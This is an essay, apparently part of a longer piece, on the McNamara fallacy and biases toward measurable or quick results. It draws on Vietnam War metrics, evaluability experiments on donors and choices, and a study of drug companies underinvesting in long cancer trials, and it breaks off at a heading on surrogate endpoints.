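The McNamara fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968. He had used statistical methods to run the Ford Motor Company, and he brought in analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to do the same for the military. During the Vietnam War, his department counted far more than enemy dead, and many of its officials knew what the numbers left out. Historians accept only some of the usual account, in which the department counted bodies, ignored whatever it could not count, and lost the war.

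### Counting enemy dead

The Vietnam War had no front line, so American commanders could not follow their progress on a map as they had in the Second World War. The United States was defending the government of South Vietnam against North Vietnamese troops and the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency in the south. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured progress, describes a summit in Honolulu in February 1966 at which McNamara and the secretary of state gave the American commander, General William Westmoreland, his goals for the year. These included raising the share of the population living in secure areas and killing enemy soldiers as fast as the enemy could replace them, which Westmoreland thought had to come first.

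*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) explains that the aim was to reach a "crossover point" at which Viet Cong deaths and defections exceeded new recruits. A body count leaves out defections and recruits. If an operation kills 100 insurgents and angers 150 villagers into joining, the insurgency grows by 50, but the body count is still 100. The army also tracked the kill ratio (American deaths compared with enemy deaths), days of large-scale operations, and ammunition used.

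Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, was a success by these measures. American units hunted a Viet Cong division north-west of Saigon, dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance and reported 1,016 enemy casualties. General William DePuy, who took charge of the fighting, was very satisfied. But the Viet Cong had withdrawn towards their bases in Cambodia, and they came back when DePuy's troops left. Daddis concludes that the operation did not break the Viet Cong's political hold on the province.

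The counts were also unreliable. Soldiers counted some bodies twice, included kills they had guessed at, and recorded dead civilians as insurgents. In 1970 the army's general counsel looked into the accusation that pressure for a high count had led troops to break the rules protecting civilians, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it.

### How a hamlet got its grade

The United States and South Vietnam set up the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to track the security of the countryside. Several hamlets, or small settlements, make up a village. At first, American advisers graded each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure) using their own judgement. Two studies in 1968 found that these grades did not always match conditions on the ground, so the US government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system.

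In the new version, which began in July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. The designers sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, a mainframe computer started with equal probabilities for all five grades. A table for each question gave the chance of each answer in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on. After each answer, the computer updated the grade probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing so given new evidence.

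Suppose the first answer is that nobody saw armed insurgents that month, and that the chance of this answer is 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.7 in a B, 0.5 in a C, 0.2 in a D and 0.1 in an E (these figures are invented). Dividing each figure by their sum, 2.4, gives new probabilities for the five grades of about 0.38, 0.29, 0.21, 0.08 and 0.04. With 5 points for an A, 4 for a B and so on down to 1 for an E, the hamlet's expected score is 3.875. If the group had no other questions, the computer would round this to 4, a B. The computer then merged the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into a single grade. When it merged two scores, it took their average and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B.

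The probabilities in the real tables were less objective than the arithmetic. For at least one of the groups, the designers got them by sending a questionnaire to officers in the field. The officers' answers varied widely, and the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

Military planners received only the final letter grade for each hamlet, so they could not see whether a B had narrowly missed an A, or whether political or military answers had lowered it. Advisers collected no data in hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled, which account for about 3 per cent of the monthly records. Villagers' opinions of the government and the war went into a separate survey, which Vietnamese interviewers began only in March 1970. Most seriously, a grade described a hamlet's condition but not its causes, so planners could not tell from it whether American action was helping or hurting.

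### What the bombing did

Air force planners used the grades, among other information, to choose where to bomb, and were more likely to target hamlets with worse grades. The effect of bombing is normally hard to measure because planners tend to bomb places where an insurgency is already growing. Dell and Querubin got around this problem by using the rounding in the hamlet grades. In a simplified system with two groups of questions, a hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.49 would get a B, while one scoring 4.7 and 4.5 would get an A. The two hamlets are practically identical, but the first is more likely to be bombed.

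Nobody had kept the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin recalculated them from surviving data tapes and the probability tables, which they found among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army base in Washington. They compared hamlets just below and just above the rounding thresholds. Their main sample has about 12,200 hamlets in some 2,265 villages and covers 1970 to 1972, after McNamara had left office.

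Scoring just below a threshold raised the share of months in which air or artillery fire struck near people's homes in a hamlet by 4.4 percentage points; the average share was 26 per cent. Dell and Querubin attribute the later differences between hamlets just below and just above a threshold to these extra strikes. They then scale up the differences to estimate the effect of going from no strikes to the average level.

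| Outcome | Average | Change due to bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack during the month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |

So the bombing strengthened the insurgency and weakened the government that the United States was trying to support. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. For guerrilla squads, the published standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 points, and the estimate for attacks is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

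Several checks support the result. Hamlets on either side of a threshold had similar levels of bombing and insurgent activity beforehand. In a 1969 pilot, staff calculated the grades but did not circulate them, and the grades had no effect on bombing. Dell and Querubin found no sign that the grades directed ground troops. Guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so insurgents moving in from elsewhere cannot fully explain the squads' growth. But the results apply only to strikes made with little intelligence, because planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever the grade.

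The grades also created a vicious circle. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade. That made more bombing likely, because the planners treated the damage their own system had recorded as a reason to bomb again.

### Yankelovich's four steps

Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster and marketing researcher, named the McNamara fallacy during the war and described it in four steps. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which he considered fine as far as it goes. They then disregard what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary number, which he considered misleading. Next they assume that what is hard to measure can't be very important, which he called blindness. Finally they say that it doesn't exist, which he called suicide.

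Restricted evaluation requires only the first half of the second step, which is to disregard what is hard to measure. An official can do that without taking the third and fourth steps.

The passage's origin is a little uncertain. Writers often date it to 1972 and to *Corporate Priorities*, a study of new demands on business, but it also appears in "The New Odds", a speech dated 15 October 1971 that Yankelovich gave at a conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York. A catalogue entry for another speech, *The Meaning of Marketing* (Zornow, 1971), confirms that the club had a speaker in New York that day. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) mentions a talk by Yankelovich to the club, but not the fallacy. The management writer Charles Handy later popularised the phrase in *The Empty Raincoat* (Kelleher, 2021, *'McNamara's' and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*).

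It is less clear whether Yankelovich was thinking of Vietnam. In his speech, which was about marketing, he praised the many strengths of McNamara's methods in business and government before warning of their weaknesses. Some accounts say he blamed the fallacy for America's defeat. But a reader of the newsletter Sketchplanations, citing a November 1971 magazine article by Yankelovich, wrote in a comment that he took the name from his experience of working with Ford when McNamara was there. The comment is weak evidence, but Yankelovich gave the speech before American forces left Vietnam in January 1973, so he cannot have been judging a finished war.

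### Did officials ignore what they could not count?

The best-known evidence that they did is an anecdote from 1962. Edward Lansdale, an air force general, reportedly told McNamara that his list of measures lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary Vietnamese villagers. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it, remarking sarcastically that Lansdale could not measure it. If the story is accurate, McNamara took at least the second of Yankelovich's steps.

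Other evidence fits the moral less well. Daddis argues that the army did not judge the war by body counts alone, as is commonly believed. Its monthly progress reports also covered the security of roads and bases, weapons lost, control of the population and the defence of hamlets. In *Judging What's Vital*, a 2011 essay for History News Network, he adds that the hamlet system alone produced about 90,000 pages of reports a month. By his account, the army collected too much data and analysed too little of it. It had also never settled whether its main task was to destroy enemy units or to win over the villages, so nobody could say which figures mattered most. With so many figures, anyone could find some to support an optimistic or a pessimistic view.

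Many of the people involved also distrusted the numbers. In a 1974 survey of generals who had served in Vietnam, 55 per cent called the kill ratio a misleading guide to progress. Hunt reports in *New Directions* that the Nixon White House thought the hamlet system's findings were vague and ambiguous. Daddis argues that most officers understood the importance of morale and political strength but reported what they could count because their military and civilian superiors wanted to see progress. Officers who gave in to this pressure treated unmeasured things as if they did not matter, though they knew otherwise. There was also a campaign in 1967 to persuade Americans that the war was going well, which *Choosing Progress* (Daddis, 2015) examines.

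McNamara was not always misled by his statistics. In December 1965 he agreed with President Johnson that no military action could guarantee victory, and added, "We have been too optimistic." In his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*, he accepted that some things cannot be counted but defended counting the dead in a war of attrition. He also wrote that American leaders had underestimated nationalism and failed to win people's hearts and minds. However, a memoir written decades later is weak evidence of what he believed in 1965, and his admission that unmeasured factors mattered does not show that he gave them any weight at the time.

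### Three different faults

The body count was a bad proxy for progress. Even an accurate count would have missed new recruits, and the count after Operation Attleboro didn't show that the Viet Cong still controlled the villages. An evaluator who tries to capture everything that matters can still make this mistake by choosing a measure that doesn't track it.

Soldiers and officers also gamed their reports. This is an incentive problem, like the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks, and it would have arisen even with a good proxy. Gaming probably affected the body count more than the hamlet grades. In a memoir, David Donovan, who saw advisers collecting the hamlet data, accused them of rushing and inflating their answers to show progress. Dell and Querubin reply that scores tended to fall during the period they studied. They also found similar effects of bombing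 in military records and opinion surveys, which advisers did not compile.

Leaving out an effect counts as restricted evaluation only if nobody had measured that effect. This description best fits the early years of the war, when commanders pursued attrition without regularly measuring how their firepower affected villagers' loyalties. It fits less well by 1970, when advisers were recording whether the Viet Cong had a guerrilla squad in the village and whether the local government could collect taxes. Planners then had data on the things that bombing was damaging, but they didn't use it to assess the effects of bombing.

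Analysts in 1971 lacked Dell and Querubin's method and the unrounded scores, but they could have compared more and less heavily bombed hamlets, using statistical controls. Dell and Querubin report that this simpler analysis gives estimates similar to their own. The analysts could not have been sure that bombing had caused the difference, since planners might have been bombing the worst places. But the result would have been a good reason to investigate, perhaps by withholding strikes from some borderline hamlets.

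It is also doubtful that the army chose firepower because its results were easy to count. Its preference for large operations and heavy weapons went back to the American Civil War. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Johnson that bombing would be worth it even if it failed, because it would answer the charge that the government had not done all it could. This political argument didn't depend on any measure of progress in Vietnam.

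The US Marines, who commanded the northernmost region of South Vietnam, put more effort than the army into protecting villages and building schools and clinics, and they preferred to measure that work. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between the two services' regions. On the marines' side, the Viet Cong attacked less often and residents had a better opinion of the United States and of their own government. The two services may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the bombing estimates. It suggests that the army passed over a better strategy, but the army's traditions explain that choice at least as well as a bias towards measurable results does.

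Researchers have since made better use of the hamlet data than the planners did. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used the same ratings to show that killings of civilians depended on how firmly each side controlled the territory. Dell and Querubin showed that the bombing had backfired. Many of the records they needed were on data tapes that would probably have been destroyed if lawyers had not subpoenaed them in a lawsuit involving IBM, which made the computers.

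## Experiments on how people weigh attributes that are easy to judge

It is hard to tell from the Vietnam records whether an official gave villagers' loyalty little weight because he had poor data on it or because he found a body count easier to use. Psychologists can separate these explanations by giving everyone the same information about two options, changing only how easy part of it is to judge, and seeing whether preferences change.

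An attribute can be hard to judge even if the evaluator knows its exact value. A donor may have a reliable estimate that a charity saves five lives per $1,000 but not know whether that is a good result for a charity. She may then give this effect little weight, even though it is assessable.

### Two music dictionaries

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students at two Chicago universities to imagine they were looking for a second-hand music dictionary and planned to spend between $10 and $50.

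| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 1993 | 1993 |
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |

Some students saw both dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each (joint evaluation). Others saw only one (separate evaluation). Students who saw both would pay more for B, but among those who saw only one, students shown A would pay more than students shown B. The gap in separate evaluation was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.1), though the reversal between the two conditions was highly significant.

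Hsee explains this with the evaluability hypothesis. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so a student who sees only one dictionary cannot make much use of the number. She can tell at once that a torn cover is a defect, so she bases her price mainly on that. When she sees both dictionaries, she learns that one has twice as many entries as the other and can take this into account. The hypothesis therefore predicts that any reversal will favour the option that is better on the harder-to-judge attribute in joint evaluation, and its rival in separate evaluation.

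Hsee tested this prediction with 112 students who set salaries for computer programmers. One candidate had written 70 programs in an invented language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. The students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than what the programs did. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that in separate evaluation, students offered an average of $32,700 to the candidate with better grades and $26,800 to the more experienced one. In joint evaluation, they offered the more experienced candidate $33,200 and the other $31,200.

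In another experiment, Hsee made a hard attribute easier to judge. Students priced CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. Students who saw only one player would pay an average of $212 for the one with less distortion and $256 for the one that held more discs. Others who saw only one player also learned that distortion on most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. They would pay $222 for the one with less distortion and $177 for the one that held more discs. So people can judge an option properly on its own if they know the range of values among its rivals.

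Knowing only the average score helps less. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on her score on an unfamiliar exam.

| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

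Students who knew the average could tell a good score from a bad one, but they hardly distinguished a good score from the best possible one. A donor who knows only what a typical charity achieves may have the same trouble distinguishing a good charity from an outstanding one.

Recent replications used Hsee's other scenarios rather than the dictionaries, and they support the effect in separate evaluation more strongly than the one in joint evaluation. *Choice Bracketing revisited* repeated the programmer study. The two candidates' salaries differed by about half a standard deviation in separate evaluation and hardly at all in joint evaluation, so preferences did not fully reverse. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated three related studies by Hsee (1998) with 403 people. In one of the original studies, people who judged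 a single set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. In the replication, people judging one option alone again often valued the lesser one more highly. The opposite preference in joint evaluation was weak in one of the two studies that tested it and close to zero in the other.

### Overheads and lives saved

Many donors look for charities that spend little on administration. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014), Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues suspected that this was partly because a percentage is easy to judge. A donor knows that overheads of 5 per cent are low because the scale runs from 0 to 100, whereas the number of lives saved per $1,000 has no such scale.

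In their first study, 94 Americans recruited online said how much they would hypothetically give, up to $500. For every $1,000 donated, Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives, while Charity B spent $50 on administration and saved two. People shown only B said they would give more than people shown only A did, but people shown both said they would give three times as much to A as to B. The overhead figure should not have mattered to anyone who cared only about saving lives, because the number of lives saved per $1,000 already accounted for administration.

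The second study, with 201 people, varied overheads and the number of lives saved separately. People who saw a single charity with overheads of 5 per cent gave an average of $284 if it saved five lives and $316 if it saved two, which is not a significant difference. When a charity that saved five lives had overheads of 90 per cent, the average donation was only $117. So overheads strongly affected how much people gave to a charity they judged on its own, while the number of lives it saved had little effect.

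Seeing charities side by side corrected most of this. Whenever donors saw a charity that saved five lives beside one that saved two, they gave more on average to the first. But the average donation to the first charity fell from $358 to $241 as its overheads rose from 5 to 90 per cent, and at 90 per cent the difference between the two charities was not quite statistically significant. Some donors may value low overheads for their own sake or, as Caviola and colleagues acknowledge, take high overheads as a sign of waste or corruption.

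The third study, with 84 participants, replaced lives with tons of carbon dioxide. Donors who saw one charity again preferred low overheads, but those who saw both had no significant preference. Perhaps the difference between 200 and 500 tons meant little to them even when shown side by side.

Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the first study with 250 people in the UK. Half of them read about charities that saved human lives and half about charities that saved animals. Each person could give up to £100, and Spiteri passed on 5 per cent of the stated amounts to real charities.

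| Average donation | Low overheads, seen alone | More effective, seen alone | Low overheads, seen together | More effective, seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola, human lives | $254 | $156 | $102 | $310 |
| Caviola, carbon dioxide | $230 | $129 | $181 | $240 |
| Spiteri, human lives | £79 | £65 | £35 | £65 |
| Spiteri, animal lives | £62 | £48 | £41 | £59 |

The pattern was the same, but the preference for low overheads in separate evaluation was weaker. For human charities, Spiteri reports a p-value of 0.045, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.09 for human charities and about 0.17 for animal charities. The reversal between separate and joint evaluation was significant for both kinds of charity. Spiteri suggests the result for animals was weaker because participants did not know which animals the charity saved and may have imagined different ones.

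In their last study, Caviola and colleagues tried to make effectiveness easier to judge without a second charity for comparison. They told some of the 143 participants that a charity saved "2 lives" and others that it saved two of every ten people at risk. The second group gave $224, compared with $287 in the first. This shows that a ratio changes donations, but it may not improve them. Saving two people out of ten does as much good as saving two out of four, but a donor who relies on the ratio would prefer the second.

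### When only one attribute is a number

Comparing options introduces a different distortion when only one of two attributes is given in numbers. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments, and published their hypotheses and methods of analysis in advance. In 20 of the experiments, people shifted towards whichever option was better on the attribute given in numbers. The other tested a possible explanation. Eight experiments, with 9,303 participants, are in the main paper, and thirteen, with 13,936, are in the supplement.

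In one experiment, researchers asked 2,000 people to imagine choosing which of two software engineers to promote. The first had a 95 per cent chance of advancing in the company and a 70 per cent chance of staying. The second had an 80 per cent chance of advancing and a 90 per cent chance of staying. Some participants saw phrases such as "almost certain" (for 95 per cent) instead of some or all of these figures, with a key that gave the number for each phrase.

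| Attributes given in numbers | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

The first two results do not differ significantly, so people made much the same choice when both attributes were in the same format. When only one attribute was in numbers, a smaller share of people chose the engineer who was better on the other. The key gave everyone the same information, so the difference must come from how people used it.

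In another experiment, 701 people at two university laboratories and a research storefront in Chicago decided which of two environmental charities would receive a real $1 donation. Charity Navigator, which rates US charities, had given the Natural Resources Defense Council the better score for accountability and finance, and the Nature Conservancy the better score for culture and community. Participants saw one of these scores as a percentage and the other as a partly filled bar. They chose the Natural Resources Defense Council 56.7 per cent of the time when the accountability and finance score was the percentage, and 41.4 per cent of the time when the culture and community score was. In a representative sample of 602 American adults, the figures were 56.0 and 25.9 per cent.

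These shifts do not show that anyone chose a worse charity, because there was no agreed measure of which was better. In a hiring experiment, choices could be measured by what participants earned. They picked a worker to answer trivia questions and received five cents for each correct answer. They knew each candidate's scores in a maths game and an angles game, and the maths score was the better guide to trivia performance. Participants earned 6 per cent less when the angles score was given as a number than when the maths score was. That loss is much smaller than the change in choices might suggest. People who are nearly indifferent between two options are the easiest to sway, and they often lose little by switching.

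Chang and colleagues think the main cause is ease of comparison. Anyone can see that 75 is three times 25, but it takes more effort to say how much better "excellent" is than "moderate". They tested this by making the numbers harder to compare. Participants chose between two plans for a park, one with more benefit to the community and one with greater efficiency. One attribute was shown in numbers and the other as bars. When the numbers were round, such as 75/100 and 25/100, showing benefit rather than efficiency in numbers raised support for the more beneficial park by 9 percentage points. When the numbers were 51/68 and 23/92, which are the same proportions, it lowered support by about 6 points. People seem to have relied on the bars when those were easier to use.

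*Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* lists explanations that fared worse. People did not think an attribute was more important because it was shown in numbers. They also did not simply misread the non-numerical format, since 78 per cent of people in one experiment recognised that the differences shown in numbers and in bars were the same size. Chang and colleagues leave open whether people trust numbers more.

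*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) supports the same mechanism with a different kind of choice. In a well-known inconsistency, people choose a safer lottery over a riskier one but put a higher cash value on the riskier one. When some participants valued each lottery by naming an equivalent probability of winning instead of a sum of money, the inconsistency disappeared on average. The measure also affected how participants valued delayed payments. They put higher values on payments with longer delays when they answered in present money, and on payments with shorter delays when they answered in time. So whether ease of comparison favours quick results depends on the measure people have to use.

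### When comparing options helps

In Hsee's and Caviola's experiments, seeing the options together led people to give more weight to an important number, whereas in Chang's, people who saw them together gave a number too much weight. These results are compatible because a number can be hard to use alone and easy to use beside another number. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* notes that in studies of joint and separate evaluation, the attribute that people can judge without a comparison is often qualitative, while the one that needs a comparison is almost always a number.

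Comparing charities worked well for Caviola's donors because both attributes were numbers and the one they had neglected mattered more. It would not help in the same way if one charity had a figure for lives saved and the other had a paragraph on how it might change government policy. Donors could compare the two, but they would find it hard to judge the size of the difference.

The two biases can also have opposite effects. Donors in Caviola's research neglected lives saved per dollar, the kind of figure that charity evaluators work hard to measure. Giving them a comparison made them rely more on measured results. If an unmeasured effect also mattered, the same comparison could worsen measurability bias.

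For the same reason, it is risky to assume that joint evaluation reveals people's true preferences. The students in Hsee's experiment had to weigh a number of entries against a verbal description of a cover, so some of them may have given the entries too much weight when they saw both dictionaries. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the reversals alone do not show whether either way of evaluating is reliable. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated experiments on how people predict their own happiness. According to FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, people who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 overestimated how much the difference would affect their happiness.

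Comparing options can also make people consider fairness. In an experiment in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, people who saw two students selling sweets to reach a target were more likely to buy from the one farther from it. People who saw only one student were more likely to buy if the student was close to the target. A committee that compares applicants might similarly favour the neediest one, even if its money would achieve more elsewhere.

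### What a grant committee could do

A committee that considers applications one at a time is like the student who sees only one dictionary. Its members may give too much weight to a tidy budget or low overheads, and too little to a cost per outcome that they have nothing to compare with. They could review applications in batches, or attach to each one the range of costs per outcome among past grants. Hsee's experiments with CD players and exam scores suggest that the range would be more useful than the average. However, a committee can supply a range only for outcomes that someone has already measured, so a range would not help them judge a novel policy campaign.

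When the committee compares applications, it should watch for attributes that are given in numbers for some effects and in prose for others. In the promotion experiment, putting both attributes in the same format corrected the bias. Making people wait ten seconds before choosing did not, and neither did pointing out how large the differences were. Chang and colleagues suggest making non-numerical information easier to compare, but they did not test this.

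Describing every effect in the same format is harder in practice than in the experiment, where every phrase had an exact numerical equivalent. A committee that rates a campaign's political influence "7 out of 10" may be making the number up, which Yankelovich, who named the McNamara fallacy, considered misleading. The committee could give a range instead. In Chang's experiments, people favoured the attribute expressed in numbers even when the numbers were ranges, so an honest range might get more attention than a written description and wouldn't imply false precision. The committee could also describe every effect in words, but it would then lose information about the size of the effects.

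A committee may also have good reasons to give numbers more weight. The experimenters made the numbers and the prose equally informative, but in a real application the number may come from a trial and the prose from the applicant's hopes. Shrinkage would then favour the measured effect. The experiments show only that people give numbers some extra weight even when the evidence is equally good. Participants also had some information on every attribute, whereas an evaluator who uses restricted evaluation leaves some effects out.

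### Lay participants and professional funders

The participants were students, online workers and members of the public. Many of Chang's participants spent about two minutes on a survey and earned 32 cents. A foundation's staff may spend weeks on a grant, question the applicant and argue with colleagues. None of these studies tested whether that much deliberation removes either bias, and a ten-second delay is a poor substitute for it.

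Experience should help with the first bias. Hsee and colleagues stress that whether an attribute is easy to judge depends on what the evaluator knows. A programme officer who has read hundreds of health proposals has a good idea of what a low cost per life saved looks like, so she can judge one proposal without comparing it with another. In a field she doesn't know, she may find this as hard as anyone else would. Hsee and colleagues also remark that academics usually choose research projects one at a time, so experts do not always make the comparisons that would help them.

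We have less reason to expect experience to correct the second bias. In the representative American sample, people who felt more comfortable with numbers were more likely to favour the charity with the better numerical score, while their skill with numbers made no significant difference. If that holds among professionals, foundations that hire people who like working with data may be more prone to the bias than the public. A foundation could test its staff for this bias by giving them the same pairs of proposals, choosing at random which effects to present in numbers, and checking whether this changes their recommendations.

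## Cancer drug trials: do companies favour quick results?

Drug companies employ professionals to decide what to develop, and clinical trial registries record much of what they decide. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) used these records in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* to examine whether companies neglect cancer drugs that take a long time to test. Their study directly tests one half of the charge against restricted evaluation, that it favours near-term work. The other half, that it favours measurable work, hardly arises here because deaths are easy to count, though researchers may have to wait many years to count enough of them.

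### Why trials of early-stage drugs take longer

A company cannot sell a drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and for cancer drugs the FDA has traditionally wanted evidence that patients live longer. A trial cannot show a difference in survival until enough patients have died. This may take a year or two in late-stage disease, but in early-stage disease most patients are often still alive after five years, and in a prevention trial most participants may never develop the cancer.

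Budish and colleagues illustrate the gap with two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, both of treatments that extended life. One treatment was for metastatic cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body, and the other was for localised cancer, which has not.

| | Metastatic | Localised |
|---|---|---|
| Typical five-year survival | About 20% | About 80% |
| Median time researchers followed patients | 12.8 months | 9.1 years |
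| Length of trial | 3 years | 18 years |
| Funder | Cougar Biotechnology, a company | National Cancer Institute, a public agency |

The delay matters commercially because a US patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing. Companies file when they discover a compound, since a rival might otherwise file first, and cheap copies usually arrive as soon as the patent expires. A company that filed on the day its trial began would have 17 years of protected sales after a three-year trial and two after an 18-year trial. A 1984 law adds half a year of protection for each year of trials, up to five years, but the extension cannot bring the remaining protection above 14 years. The drug with the 18-year trial would then have seven protected years, compared with 17 for the drug with the three-year trial.

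### Waiting, patents and impatience

Waiting longer for evidence makes a drug less valuable to everyone. Suppose each year of use counts for 5 per cent less than the year before, because people prefer benefits sooner and a better drug may come along. A drug that arrives after 18 years is then worth 46 per cent as much as an identical drug that arrives after three. A government that cared only about patients would also prefer the earlier drug, so this preference is not a bias.

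Patents and impatience, by contrast, make the company value a drug differently from society. Managers may discount the future more heavily than society does, for example because they face pressure to show short-term profits. The table below applies Budish and colleagues' formula to trials of 3 and 18 years, using invented discount rates and ignoring the 1984 extension. It shows the value the company places on its years without competition as a share of the value society places on all the drug's useful years. The impatient company discounts each later year by a further 5 per cent.

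| | 3-year trial | 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent patent, patient company | 100% | 100% |
| 20-year patent, patient company | 58% | 10% |
| Permanent patent, impatient company | 44% | 20% |
| 20-year patent, impatient company | 36% | 4% |

If a company is patient and its patent never expires, a longer trial reduces its interest in a drug at the same rate as society's. The company's interest falls faster than society's if the patent runs from filing or the company is impatient.

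Only the wait for evidence concerns assessability. If a drug needed no trial but its factory took 18 years to build, patents and impatience would distort the company's choice in the same way. A company may also turn down a slow drug that it expects to save more lives, because it will earn little from the drug after the patent expires. That is different from leaving an effect out of an evaluation because nobody can estimate it.

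### Companies and public funders compared

Budish and colleagues matched trials from 1973 to 2011 in a National Cancer Institute registry with survival records for American patients. About 6,100 trials enrolled patients with localised cancer, for which the five-year survival rate was roughly 70 per cent. Almost 12,000 enrolled patients with metastatic cancer, for which the rate was roughly 10 per cent. Only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost to each cancer did not weaken the pattern, which also held when comparing stages of the same cancer.

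*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* (2018) disputes this finding because companies in its data mostly sponsored trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, several of which have high survival rates. But these cancers are common and have large markets. Comparing cancers of different organs also doesn't show whether companies prefer late-stage to early-stage patients with the same cancer.

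Society also has a reason to prefer drugs that can be developed quickly, so Budish and colleagues compared privately funded trials with publicly funded ones. For each 10-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 per cent and the number of privately funded trials by 13 per cent, a difference of 4.4 points. They describe the private decline as about 35 per cent larger, but they divided the difference by the private decline. Relative to the public decline, the private decline is about 51 per cent larger. Over the 60-point gap between metastatic and localised cancer, these estimates imply that public trials fall by about 40 per cent and private trials by about 54 per cent. Companies would therefore run 23 per cent fewer trials for localised cancer than if they had followed the public pattern.

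This is a rough measure of the bias, because it counts trials rather than money and the registry names a sponsor for only about half of them. Public funders may deliberately support what companies neglect, which would make the gap larger than companies' actual departure from the best allocation. But many public trials test new uses for existing drugs, which would pull public research towards private priorities and make the gap too small. The evidence is starker for trials that lasted more than 20 years. Of the roughly 120 with a known sponsor, essentially all were public, and the six private entries probably have mistyped dates.

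Prevention drugs fit the same pattern. Budish and colleagues found six that the FDA had approved. Two of them, including tamoxifen for breast cancer, depended mainly on publicly funded trials. Companies developed the other four with the help of surrogate outcomes, or early stand-ins. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, showed that the vaccines prevented infection with human papillomavirus, without waiting to see who developed cancer.

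### Blood cancers

Research on early-stage cancers might be scarce simply because the science is harder or the demand weaker. Budish and colleagues tested this explanation using blood cancers (leukaemias and lymphomas), for which the FDA accepts blood-cell counts and related measures as surrogates for survival. In a sample of approvals, the FDA had relied on surrogates for 92 per cent of blood cancer drugs and 53 per cent of other cancer drugs. If waiting for survival evidence deters research, it should deter less research on blood cancers.

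Blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. The published coefficients imply that this lead falls to about 78 per cent after adjusting for the number of patients, and to about 59 per cent after adjusting for life-years lost. The Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025) describes the 112 per cent as extra private investment, but the figure includes both public and private trials.

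The pattern within blood cancers is stronger evidence than their total number of trials. Blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials. Among cancers that kill quickly, where using a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials in this group too. This doesn't rule out a scientific advantage limited to blood cancers that kill more slowly. From the same comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises research on it by 7 to 23 per cent.

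Survival also improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers between 1973 and 2003. If the others had followed the same trend, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. Budish and colleagues convert this into 1.07 extra years of life per patient, or about 890,000 life-years for all Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003. At $100,000 per life-year, the loss is $89 billion, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. This is the loss from long trials rather than from companies' bias, because shorter trials would help patients even if companies and society had the same priorities.

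### How well surrogates predict survival

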